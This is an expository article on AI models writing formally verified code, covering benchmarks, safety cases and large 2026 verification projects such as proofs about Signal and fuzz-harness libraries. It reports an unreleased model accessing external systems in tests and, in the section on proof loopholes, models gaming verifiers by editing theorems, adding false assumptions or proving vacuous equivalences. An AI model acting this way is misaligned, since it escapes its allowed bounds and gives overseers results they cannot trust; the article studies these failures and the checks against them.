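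ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing projects continue. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

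According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has two parts. One develops open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The other applies such methods to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

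ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to critics like Dickson. The change still moves the programme towards problems with much better world models. One earlier project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, involved interviewing more than 80 professionals and building a library of models. A team proving a firewall correct can start from existing definitions of its programming language and network protocols, but must still decide what the firewall should block. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

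### Safety cases

Meanwhile, AI companies have had to decide whether to keep training models without such a guarantee. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

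*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet. The developers would list the ways it could do so and give evidence against each, such as a proof that the operating-system kernel keeps programs isolated from each other, a review of the network settings, and a record of engineers' failed attempts to break out.

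A machine can check the proof about the kernel, but people have to judge whether the list is complete and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If someone discovers a new escape route, the whole argument can fail even though the proof is still valid. The developers also have to show that the kernel they proved correct is the one running on the training machines, and that nobody has changed its settings since.

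## Controlled tests of AI models that write code with proofs

Since nobody can prove that an AI model always writes correct programs, the model has to deliver each program with a proof that a tool can check. This is useful only if models often succeed, so researchers measure their success rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In the basic task, the model receives a specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The model succeeds if a tool such as Dafny, Lean or Verus (which checks Rust programs) accepts both. Scores have risen quickly since 2024, but many measure something narrower than they appear to.

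### A loop invariant and the repair loop

The Dafny program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is adapted from an example in *AxDafny* by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026).

```
method Total(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
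    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. The two invariants have no effect when the program runs. They are there so that Dafny can prove the postcondition, which it does in three steps:

1. The second invariant holds before the first pass, because k and total are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. If total is k(k + 1)/2 before a pass, it is k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) afterwards. This equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the new value of k.
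3. The loop stops only when k ≥ n, and the first invariant gives k ≤ n. So k = n, and total is n(n + 1)/2.

Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it is correct. Dafny does not run the loop, so afterwards it can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop has stopped. Suppose a model writes the second invariant as total == k * (k - 1) / 2. This holds at the start, but after the first pass total is 1 and the formula gives 0. Dafny reports that the loop does not preserve this invariant, and the model can then change the minus sign to a plus.

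Most of the tests automate this exchange. The model drafts a program with its annotations, the verifier checks the draft, and a script returns any errors to the model, which revises the draft until the verifier accepts it or the attempts run out. The structure is the same as in counterexample-guided synthesis, but with an AI model proposing the candidates. In Lean, the model writes proof commands instead of invariants, and the errors include any unproved goals.

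### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call the task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an English description without anyone proving anything about it. They assembled 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They drew these from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used AI models to translate many of them from one language to another.

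Nine models each had five attempts at each task, or ten on one particularly hard set. Together they solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved fewer. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% in Dafny, and GPT-5 solved 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

Results differ between the languages for several reasons. In Dafny and Verus, a solver finds most of the proof steps, whereas in Lean the model has to write commands for them. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but Verus programs normally use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model must also prove that no result is too large to fit. In Verus, the program above would need a limit on n. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models have had fewer examples to learn from. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that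 models have trained mostly on mathematics rather than code. They also note that a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals all the time, while their procedure showed them to the model only five times.

The three averages also cover different mixtures of tasks. Some sources supplied tasks in all three languages, and for these the shares solved by at least one model were:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
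|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen, a collection of verified programs | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Verina, a benchmark of short programs | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Documentation of the numerical library NumPy (larger set) | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The languages usually rank in the same order, but the models did better in Lean than in Verus on tasks involving very large numbers. The NumPy tasks in Lean used a feature so new that the models' training data probably included little of it. Without these tasks, the Lean average would be about 33%.

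Even the tasks within one row differ slightly, because translation can change a specification. In a random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the three tools more fairly by aligning specifications of the same classical algorithms across them.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in little more than a year. In this easier task, the model gets a finished Dafny program with the invariants and other hints deleted, and only has to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. The benchmark, DafnyBench, contains 782 such programs. The 68% was the best result of a single model in June 2024, while the 96% counts every program that at least one of several models completed. The best single model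 in 2025 reached 89%, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 68%.

### Higher scores in 2026

The low Lean score in 2025 may have been partly due to the test procedure. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeats 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. Under the original procedure, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 solved in 2025. When it could reason, use a record of all its earlier attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% in at most ten steps. The same changes raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from zero to 36.6%.

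Repeated attempts matter in Dafny too. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, an agent that keeps notes on its failed attempts and can revise its work up to twenty times. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of DafnyBench in a single attempt and 92.7% as part of AxDafny. Most of the gain came in the first five attempts. Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but they leave out the 89% from the vericoding tests. Including it would reduce the lead to about 3.5 points.

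They also translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications, for which the model has to write both the program and the proof. AxDafny solved 56.4% of these, including 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 on its own solved 11.6%, but it had only one attempt, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the error messages and how much from trying again.

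Breen and colleagues then ran AxDafny's 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the specifications captured the right answers. But the specifications set no limit on running time, so the agent could choose slow algorithms that are easy to prove correct. Some of the delay came from Dafny's translation of the programs into Python.

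For current models, the proof is usually harder to write than the program. VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of 946 competition problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that in tests by the benchmark's makers, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the description for 92% of the problems. Given a correct program and its specification, it completed the Verus proof for only 14%.

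The newest Lean results are much higher. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system developed at Amazon Web Services that uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. An agent that gets stuck can hand parts of the proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. In October 2026 the team reported that EasyProver had settled all 189 tasks in Verina.

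This result is not comparable with the 25% in the table above, because those models also had to write the program. EasyProver received a fixed theorem and could change only its proof. It could also settle a task by proving the theorem false, which is necessary because some of Verina's specifications contain errors. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents proved that no program can meet 12 of the specifications.

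With Verina exhausted, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder set called AEGIS. An AI model writes Rust programs for exercises from the website LeetCode, and a tool translates them into Lean. Another AI agent then states theorems about the translated programs. Because the translation preserves Rust's fixed-size integers and array limits, a proof must also show that nothing overflows and that every array access is within bounds. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 theorems, with half an hour for each. Some of the rest are false, because AI agents can state false theorems by mistake and are also asked to state some on purpose.

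### When the model also writes the specification

In practice, people often start with an English description and no formal specification. Some benchmarks therefore have the model write the specification too, so their makers need a way to tell whether it is right. *P³* (2026) classifies benchmarks by whether the model must produce only the proof, the program and the proof, or the specification as well. CLEVER and Verina require all three, although researchers often use only part of these benchmarks, as the EasyProver team did.

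*CLEVER* (2025) has the strictest test. Each of its 161 problems comes with a reference specification, which the model does not see while it writes its own. The model then has to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If P is the generated specification and Q the reference, the theorem is:

for every program f: (for all inputs x, P(f, x)) ↔ (for all inputs x, Q(f, x))

The model's specification and the reference specification must be satisfied by exactly the same programs. If a model specified sorting only as "the output is in ascending order", the equivalence proof would fail, because a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy that specification but not the reference. After proving equivalence, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed the whole process for 1 problem out of 161, with a ten-minute limit.

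Three newer agents did far better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source agent OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. Claude Code did best, completing 59 problems. It also had up to an hour for each step, so the gain is not due to better models alone.

When the agents failed, they often argued that the reference specification was wrong, and they were usually right. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, then the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version for all inputs, because some inputs are invalid. Other references were too weak. Four problems were impossible because of parts of the benchmark that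 the agents could not change. One, for example, effectively required proving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers.

Flawed references can raise a score as well as lower it. Claude Code proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's references, but 34 of those references were flawed, so about a third of its accepted proofs were valid proofs of the wrong specification.

The equivalence test also has a loophole. If no program can satisfy P and no program can satisfy Q, both sides of the theorem are false for every f, so the theorem is true. For example, P could require a number that is both even and odd, and Q could require a list of negative length. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

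A more basic difficulty is that an English description can have several reasonable meanings. One CLEVER problem asks for code that checks whether a date has the form mm-dd-yyyy, but does not specify whether a month may have a single digit. A model that chooses a different reading from the reference fails, even if its specification is sensible. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every acceptable reading of each of the 105 problems where it had not yet matched the reference. Claude produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched.

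They therefore also counted how often an agent wrote a defensible specification of its own and then a program that provably met it. Claude Code did this for 151 (96%) of the 157 problems that remained after excluding the four impossible ones. An earlier version of the study, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, gave a similar figure of 98%. But in this count the agents themselves judged whether a specification was defensible. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but CLEVER's developers reviewed only the findings about the benchmark, not the agents' specifications. The 96% figure is therefore less firmly established than the count of 59 problems that passed the original test.

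### Cheaper ways to compare specifications

An equivalence proof is often difficult even when both specifications are right, so other benchmarks use examples. For each problem, VeriContest provides correct cases, which a specification must accept, and deliberately altered cases, which it must reject. For sorting, an altered case could pair the input [3, 1, 2] with an empty list as output, which the specification "the output is in ascending order" would wrongly accept. Verina first uses an AI-based prover to try to prove that the generated specification is neither too weak nor too strong. This rarely gives an answer, according to Sosso and colleagues, so Verina, like VeriContest, mostly relies on tests, which can miss differences between specifications.

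VeriBench uses an AI model as the judge. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, give each agent a Python program with its documentation and tests. The agent has to rewrite the program in Lean, decide which theorems should hold, and prove them. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = ∛(a · b · c)

Here a is the share of files that Lean accepts as well formed, b is the share of stated theorems with a finished proof, and c is the judge's estimate of how closely the theorems match the reference. The score is the cube root of their product, which is low if any one of them is low, whereas an average would let a good result compensate for a bad one. Codex with GPT-5.4 had a = 1, b = 0.237 and c = 0.102, which gives a score of 0.29, though this is not the share of tasks it solved. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral, a model specialised in Lean,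 scored 0.10.

Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorem is at least as hard as proving it. The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that ran inside Claude Code. The researchers compared a different AI judge with human ratings and found a moderate correlation of 0.61, but did not calibrate the judge they used. The reference files are also unfinished, with about 43% of their theorems unproved. Most importantly, the CLEVER audit showed that a specification can differ from the reference and still be sound. VeriBench shows that agents state different theorems from the ones its curators chose, but it does not measure how often the agents' theorems are wrong.

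### Loopholes in the proofs

A model can also pass by avoiding the proof. Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume a fact without proving it, which is useful in unfinished work. If a program assumes something false, the verifier accepts every later claim because each follows from the false assumption. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it also allows new axioms. A contradictory precondition has the same effect as a false assumption. If a function requires n > 0 and n < 0, any postcondition is provable because no input satisfies the precondition.

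In early runs, Sosso and colleagues found that Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits turned failures into apparent successes. They then added a check that restores the original text and tells the model to continue. Bursuc and colleagues reject any answer that contains a known shortcut. They also looked for a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one part of the file and closes it in another so that the specification in between is commented out, but did not find it. EasyProver keeps everything up to the end of the theorem statement unchanged. A separate program then rebuilds the finished file and lists the axioms the proof depends on.

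### Familiar problems and short programs

Models may have seen some of the tasks in training. The CLEVER problems come from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that has been public since 2021, and CLEVER itself appeared online in February 2025. Sosso and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain their main findings. A model that remembered the reference specifications would repeat their errors, but the agents found them. CLEVER had also published complete correctness proofs for only 4 of its problems. This reasoning is convincing for the errors, but the agents could still have remembered how to write the programs. Of the vericoding specifications that Bursuc and colleagues released, 6,174 were new, but many of these were translations of older public tasks.

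The programs are also small. According to *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), the programs in the 46 Verina tasks that come with a reference proof have a median length of one line. For 139 of the other tasks, the median is eight lines. Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark are under 100 lines long, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions were more likely to fail.

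High scores on such tasks may not carry over to larger programs, where a proof also depends on what other functions guarantee. KVerus, an AI system that writes Verus proofs, was built for these larger programs. *KVerus* (2026) reports one set of runs in which the system completed 65 of 78 proofs for basic programming exercises (83%), but only 52 of 166 for the memory-management system CortenMM (31%).

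## Large AI-written proofs of real software in 2026

In 2026, several groups had AI agents write proofs about software that people rely on. Some of these proofs run to millions of lines, and nobody reads them in full. The statement that the proof checker accepts is far shorter, so people can read it and check what it leaves out. Some theorems are about a model of a program, others about its source code or machine code.

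### lean-zip

Kim Morrison works at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit group that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The result is lean-zip, the program behind the zlib theorem that De Moura describes. For data d below the size limit and any compression level n, this round-trip theorem is:

decompress(compress(d, n)) = d

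The specification comes almost directly from the task, since decompressing a compressed file should return the original. Proving that an implementation meets it is harder. The zlib format compresses data in two stages. The first replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy, so "banana" can become b, a, n and the instruction "go back 2 and copy 3 letters". The decoder copies the a and the n, then the a it has just written. A decoder that copied all three letters at once would read a position that is still empty. The second stage replaces each symbol with a string of bits, using shorter strings for common symbols. No string is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always find where each one ends.

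If D₁ undoes the first stage E₁, and D₂ undoes the second stage E₂, then

D₁(D₂(E₂(E₁(d)))) = D₁(E₁(d)) = d

and a proof can deal with one stage at a time.

The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. It does not constrain what the decoder does with other data, such as an archive downloaded from a stranger. The theorem is also about Lean functions, so anyone relying on it must trust the compiler and run-time system that turn those functions into a working program. An audit later found faults in code that the theorem does not cover.

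### lf-lean

Theorem, a company that applies AI to formal verification, chose a task for which a tool can generate the specifications. Its lf-lean project translates all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a widely used textbook on proofs about programs, from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, the tool generates a condition that a correct translation must meet, and AI models write the translation and the proof.

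For example, the textbook builds whole numbers from O (zero) and S (the next number), while Lean has whole numbers of its own. Let φ convert one kind into the other, so that φ(O) = 0 and φ(S n) = φ(n) + 1. If add is the textbook's addition and add′ is the translation, the condition is that for all a and b:

φ(add(a, b)) = add′(φ(a), φ(b))

A model that translated addition as multiplication would fail at 1 and 1, because 1 + 1 is 2 and 1 × 1 is 1. This kind of check is weaker for theorems than for definitions. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so if equivalence were the only test, "0 = 0" would count as a translation of every theorem in the book. A useful check must also compare the statements' structure.

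Theorem reports about two person-days of work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years without AI. But the textbook already contained the definitions and theorems, and many solutions to its exercises are online, so the models may have been trained on them. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger translation. Coding agents working in parallel ported the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks, but Leroy and his colleagues had already worked out what to prove about CompCert and how.

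### Rust source code

Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt is part of Windows. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it was rewriting parts of the library in Rust and proving them correct in Lean. One of the first algorithms was ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. For the specification, experts transcribe the published standard into Lean, and other experts can compare the Lean version with the standard line by line.

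A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Rust forbids one part of a program from changing a value while another part is using it, so Aeneas can turn a function that changes a value into one that returns a new value. Suppose a Rust function adds 1 to a 32-bit number x in place. Its Lean version returns either a new number or a failure, and a theorem about it might be:

if x < 2³² − 1, then add_one(x) succeeds and returns x + 1

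The precondition is necessary because adding one to the largest 32-bit number gives a result that doesn't fit in 32 bits. The proof covers the source code as Aeneas translates it, so anyone relying on the proof must trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. Microsoft also converts the Rust code into C for customers who need C, and those customers must trust that conversion as well. Experts built the method and the first proofs, so SymCrypt is better evidence for the method than for AI's ability to write proofs.

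Signal Shot applies the same method to the messaging service Signal. The partners announced the project on 21 April 2026 (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026) and want to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. The partners are Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, and they combine Aeneas with AI, Lean's automatic proof tools, and its libraries of mathematics and computer science (Lean FRO, 2026).

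In slides for the foundation, Tegmark, Braga and Kukovec use an example from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for arithmetic modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Like Fiat Cryptography's routines for this prime, the library splits each number into five 51-bit pieces, each stored in a 64-bit word. After a calculation, it moves any bits beyond the lowest 51 in each word to the next word, and it multiplies those from the last word by 19 and adds them to the first. The theorem is that this step doesn't change the number's remainder modulo p. It needs no precondition, because the extra part of a 64-bit word is always less than 2¹³, and 19 times that, added to a 51-bit number, fits in 64 bits.

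Signal had some proofs before Signal Shot. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for the core of the protocol's new post-quantum component. These proofs run automatically whenever engineers change the code, so the engineers find out if a change breaks a proved property.

### A tested copy of Python

Where no reliable translator exists, an agent can copy a program into Lean by hand. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. One of its functions counts the numbers from lo up to, but not including, hi, in steps of a given size. If step > 0 and lo < hi, it returns

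1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

and drops any remainder. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy uses arithmetic that wraps around past 2⁶⁴, as it does in C, and every proof assumes that the step is not zero.

The agents test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone proves anything about it. A second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026 the reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the faults let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

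But the theorems are about the copies, and only the tests connect the copies to the C code. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem proved about the copy may be false of Python. The faults are easier to confirm because a developer can run the failing example in Python itself.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about machine code, a method that needs neither a translator nor a copy of the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project, OSS-Verify, as a response to AI models that can easily find and exploit bugs. OSS-Verify took its specifications from existing tests.

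A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of random or slightly altered inputs and waits for it to crash. A library can't run on its own, so somebody first writes a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, the harness might treat the bytes as a picture file, decode it and release the memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for more than 1,000 open-source projects. Claude turned them into statements of roughly this form:

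for every input x shorter than 64 MB: the compiled harness, run on x, exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). According to *Pre-QED* (2026), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the proofs themselves need almost no manual review.

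The property is usually weak. An image library that turned every picture black would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. But a harness can contain assertions, and then the theorem covers them too. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the input, a proof that it always exits normally is also a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's. The strength of each theorem depends on which checks the harness's writer included, often years earlier and for a different purpose.

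The theorem also covers only the calls that the harness makes. A proof for a harness that decodes one picture gives no guarantee for a program that decodes two in a row, where the second might use memory left over from the first. For this reason, *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses are suitable specifications. The criticism is fair, and a library's users should not treat the theorem as a guarantee for their own programs. But the developers already relied on these harnesses to find crashes, and a proof about all inputs below the limit is much stronger evidence than a fuzzer's failure to find a crash.

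### Faults found along the way

If some input makes a program crash, nobody can prove that it always exits normally, and the failed proof often shows where the fault is. RBC-Ukraine reports that the work uncovered hundreds of hidden faults. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely find such faults because they mostly try small inputs that run quickly.

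In a decompression routine, a counter that cannot hold negative numbers could drop below zero and jump to its largest value, and the program could then write outside its memory region. Another library read outside the permitted range when certain file operations ran in a particular order. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular parser for XML files, and a logical error that allowed a restriction on loading files to fail. This error may not crash anything, so Claude probably found it by studying the code for the proof. Claude repaired faults and proved the repaired versions.

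Anthropic says that software verified in this way can still contain bugs. The proofs cover single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file, and they assume a simplified description of Linux. The machine code is for RISC-V processors, while most servers, laptops and phones use x86 or ARM. Compilers produce different instructions for those processors, and some libraries contain code written for one type of processor, so the theorems do not cover the versions of the verified libraries that most people run.

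The trusted base includes the harness, the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the OCaml compiler, operating system and hardware on which Rocq runs. It excludes the compiler that produced the RISC-V code, because the theorem is about that compiler's output. The 64 MB limit matters less because, according to *Pre-QED*, anyone can raise it by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof.

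A week later, the security company Zellic published a similar result for x86, whose instruction set is much harder to describe than RISC-V. Zellic and its partner V12 used AI models guided by experts. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this is the first published proof to cover a whole run of a 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the standard C library. The result suggests that the approach can be extended to common processors, but it covers only one program, far less than the 123 libraries.

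### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented a proof of much stronger properties, again about machine code. AlphaProof Code, its system, is a group of AI agents that work with human experts. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the system's first large target, the core cryptographic protections of Signal. The code comes from libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages.

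A conversation on Signal begins with a procedure called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret. It works even if the recipient is offline, because their phone has left the necessary information on a server. From then on, every message has its own key. In simplified form, the sender computes

(cᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = KDF(cᵢ)

where mᵢ encrypts message i, cᵢ₊₁ is saved for the next message, and KDF is a key derivation function. The phone then deletes cᵢ and mᵢ. Computing KDF is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. A thief who copies c₁₀ from a phone can therefore compute the keys for message 10 and later messages in this chain, but not those for messages 1 to 9.

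The two phones also protect later messages by regularly exchanging fresh secrets and mixing them into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to either phone doesn't know the fresh secrets, so the stolen value soon becomes useless. Signal's current method, the Triple Ratchet, takes fresh secrets from both conventional and post-quantum cryptography, so an attacker has to defeat both.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the theorems cover both PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. The properties are confidentiality, authentication (each side knows whom it is talking to), and protection for messages sent before and after certain key thefts. The guarantee for later messages fails if the thief keeps access to the phone. PQXDH is designed to keep messages confidential even from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its mutual authentication still depends on conventional cryptography.

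### How people and agents divided the work

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents based on the model Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the agents first had to define in Lean what each instruction of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, does to the registers and memory, and how Linux runs a program.

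The proof has two main parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the machine code. Together they support an argument of this kind:

1. If the basic cryptographic operations behave as assumed, the protocol keeps its promises.
2. The machine code carries out the protocol.
3. So, under the same assumption, the machine code keeps those promises.

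The second part matters because a sound protocol gives no protection if a program implements it incorrectly. The whole project took four weeks.

Published figures for the length of the proof differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million lines", while Tom's Hardware reports two parts that add up to 6.5 million, the total Libnanews also gives. The difference may depend on which files count as proof, and it hardly affects the guarantee, since Lean checks all of them.

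The number of lines that people have to trust matters more. Libnanews puts the specification and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, or one trusted line for about every 250 lines of proof. That leaves people much less to read, but it is still about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. The description of AArch64 and Linux can be reused because it is the same for any program. The agents also audited the finished work and selected about 1% of it for people to check again. An agent can miss a mistake in a definition, so the experts' review of the specifications is the better safeguard.

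### Testing the specification with old bugs

The DeepMind team tested whether the specification was too weak by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases AlphaProof Code produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the version secure, because such an attempt can fail for many reasons. If the specification had been too weak to exclude the bugs, no such proof would exist. But the team knew about both bugs when it chose them. A larger test might have other experts insert faults without telling the people who write the specifications, and then measure how many of those faults the theorems exclude.

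UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. So the project increased confidence in code that was probably already sound, whereas Anthropic and Theorem's work also exposed many faults.

### What the Signal theorem covers

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) makes clear that the theorem is about a small test program built around libsignal. Its coverage is roughly as follows:

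| Part of the system | How the proof treats it |
|---|---|
| Setting up one-to-one sessions and exchanging messages | proved for the compiled test program |
| Basic cryptographic operations | assumed to meet their contracts |
| AArch64 instructions and Linux | trusted descriptions |
| Features of libsignal that the test program doesn't use | not covered |
| The Signal app and the rest of the phone | not covered |

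The theorem is about a test program on Linux, while phones run the Signal app on Android or iOS. Kohli and Chaudhuri therefore seem to overstate the result when they say, as quoted by ETV Bharat, that the proof covers the exact code running on devices. The proof also doesn't cover WhatsApp, even though WhatsApp uses the same protocol. According to Tom's Hardware, such a proof probably wouldn't detect extra code in an app that secretly copied a user's messages.

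The assumption about cryptographic operations combines two claims. The first is that the code for an operation computes the right result. Researchers can prove this, as in Signal Shot's theorem about curve25519-dalek, but that theorem covers Rust source code, so somebody would still have to connect it to the machine code. The second is that no attacker can reverse the operation in a practical amount of time. Nobody can currently prove this. A proof that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse would also show that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

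Kohli and Chaudhuri also call this the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol of this kind. The qualifications matter because Jonathan Protzenko and colleagues published a verified implementation of the Signal protocol in 2019, but they wrote that code themselves in order to verify it. The DeepMind team started with code that Signal's engineers had written for use, which is harder to verify because it wasn't designed to make proofs easy.

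### Has AI removed the cost barrier?

Kleppmann argues that AI will completely change the economics of verification. A company has a financial reason to prove its software correct if

cost of the proof < expected loss from the faults it prevents

Proofs like seL4's and CompCert's took experts years, which made such proofs too expensive for most software. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, they will be worth the cost for many more programs. Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the need for proofs, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than ask people to review it. De Moura thinks lean-zip shows that AI is already capable enough, and that the remaining obstacle is the readiness of the proof tools.

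The projects of 2026 are good evidence that AI can write very long proofs about real software, but they don't show how often it succeeds. Measuring a success rate requires choosing targets in advance and counting the failures, as in the benchmark tests. Here the researchers chose their own targets and published the successes. The 123 libraries are about a tenth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, but this isn't a success rate, because the restriction to single-threaded programs excluded some of the other projects from the start.

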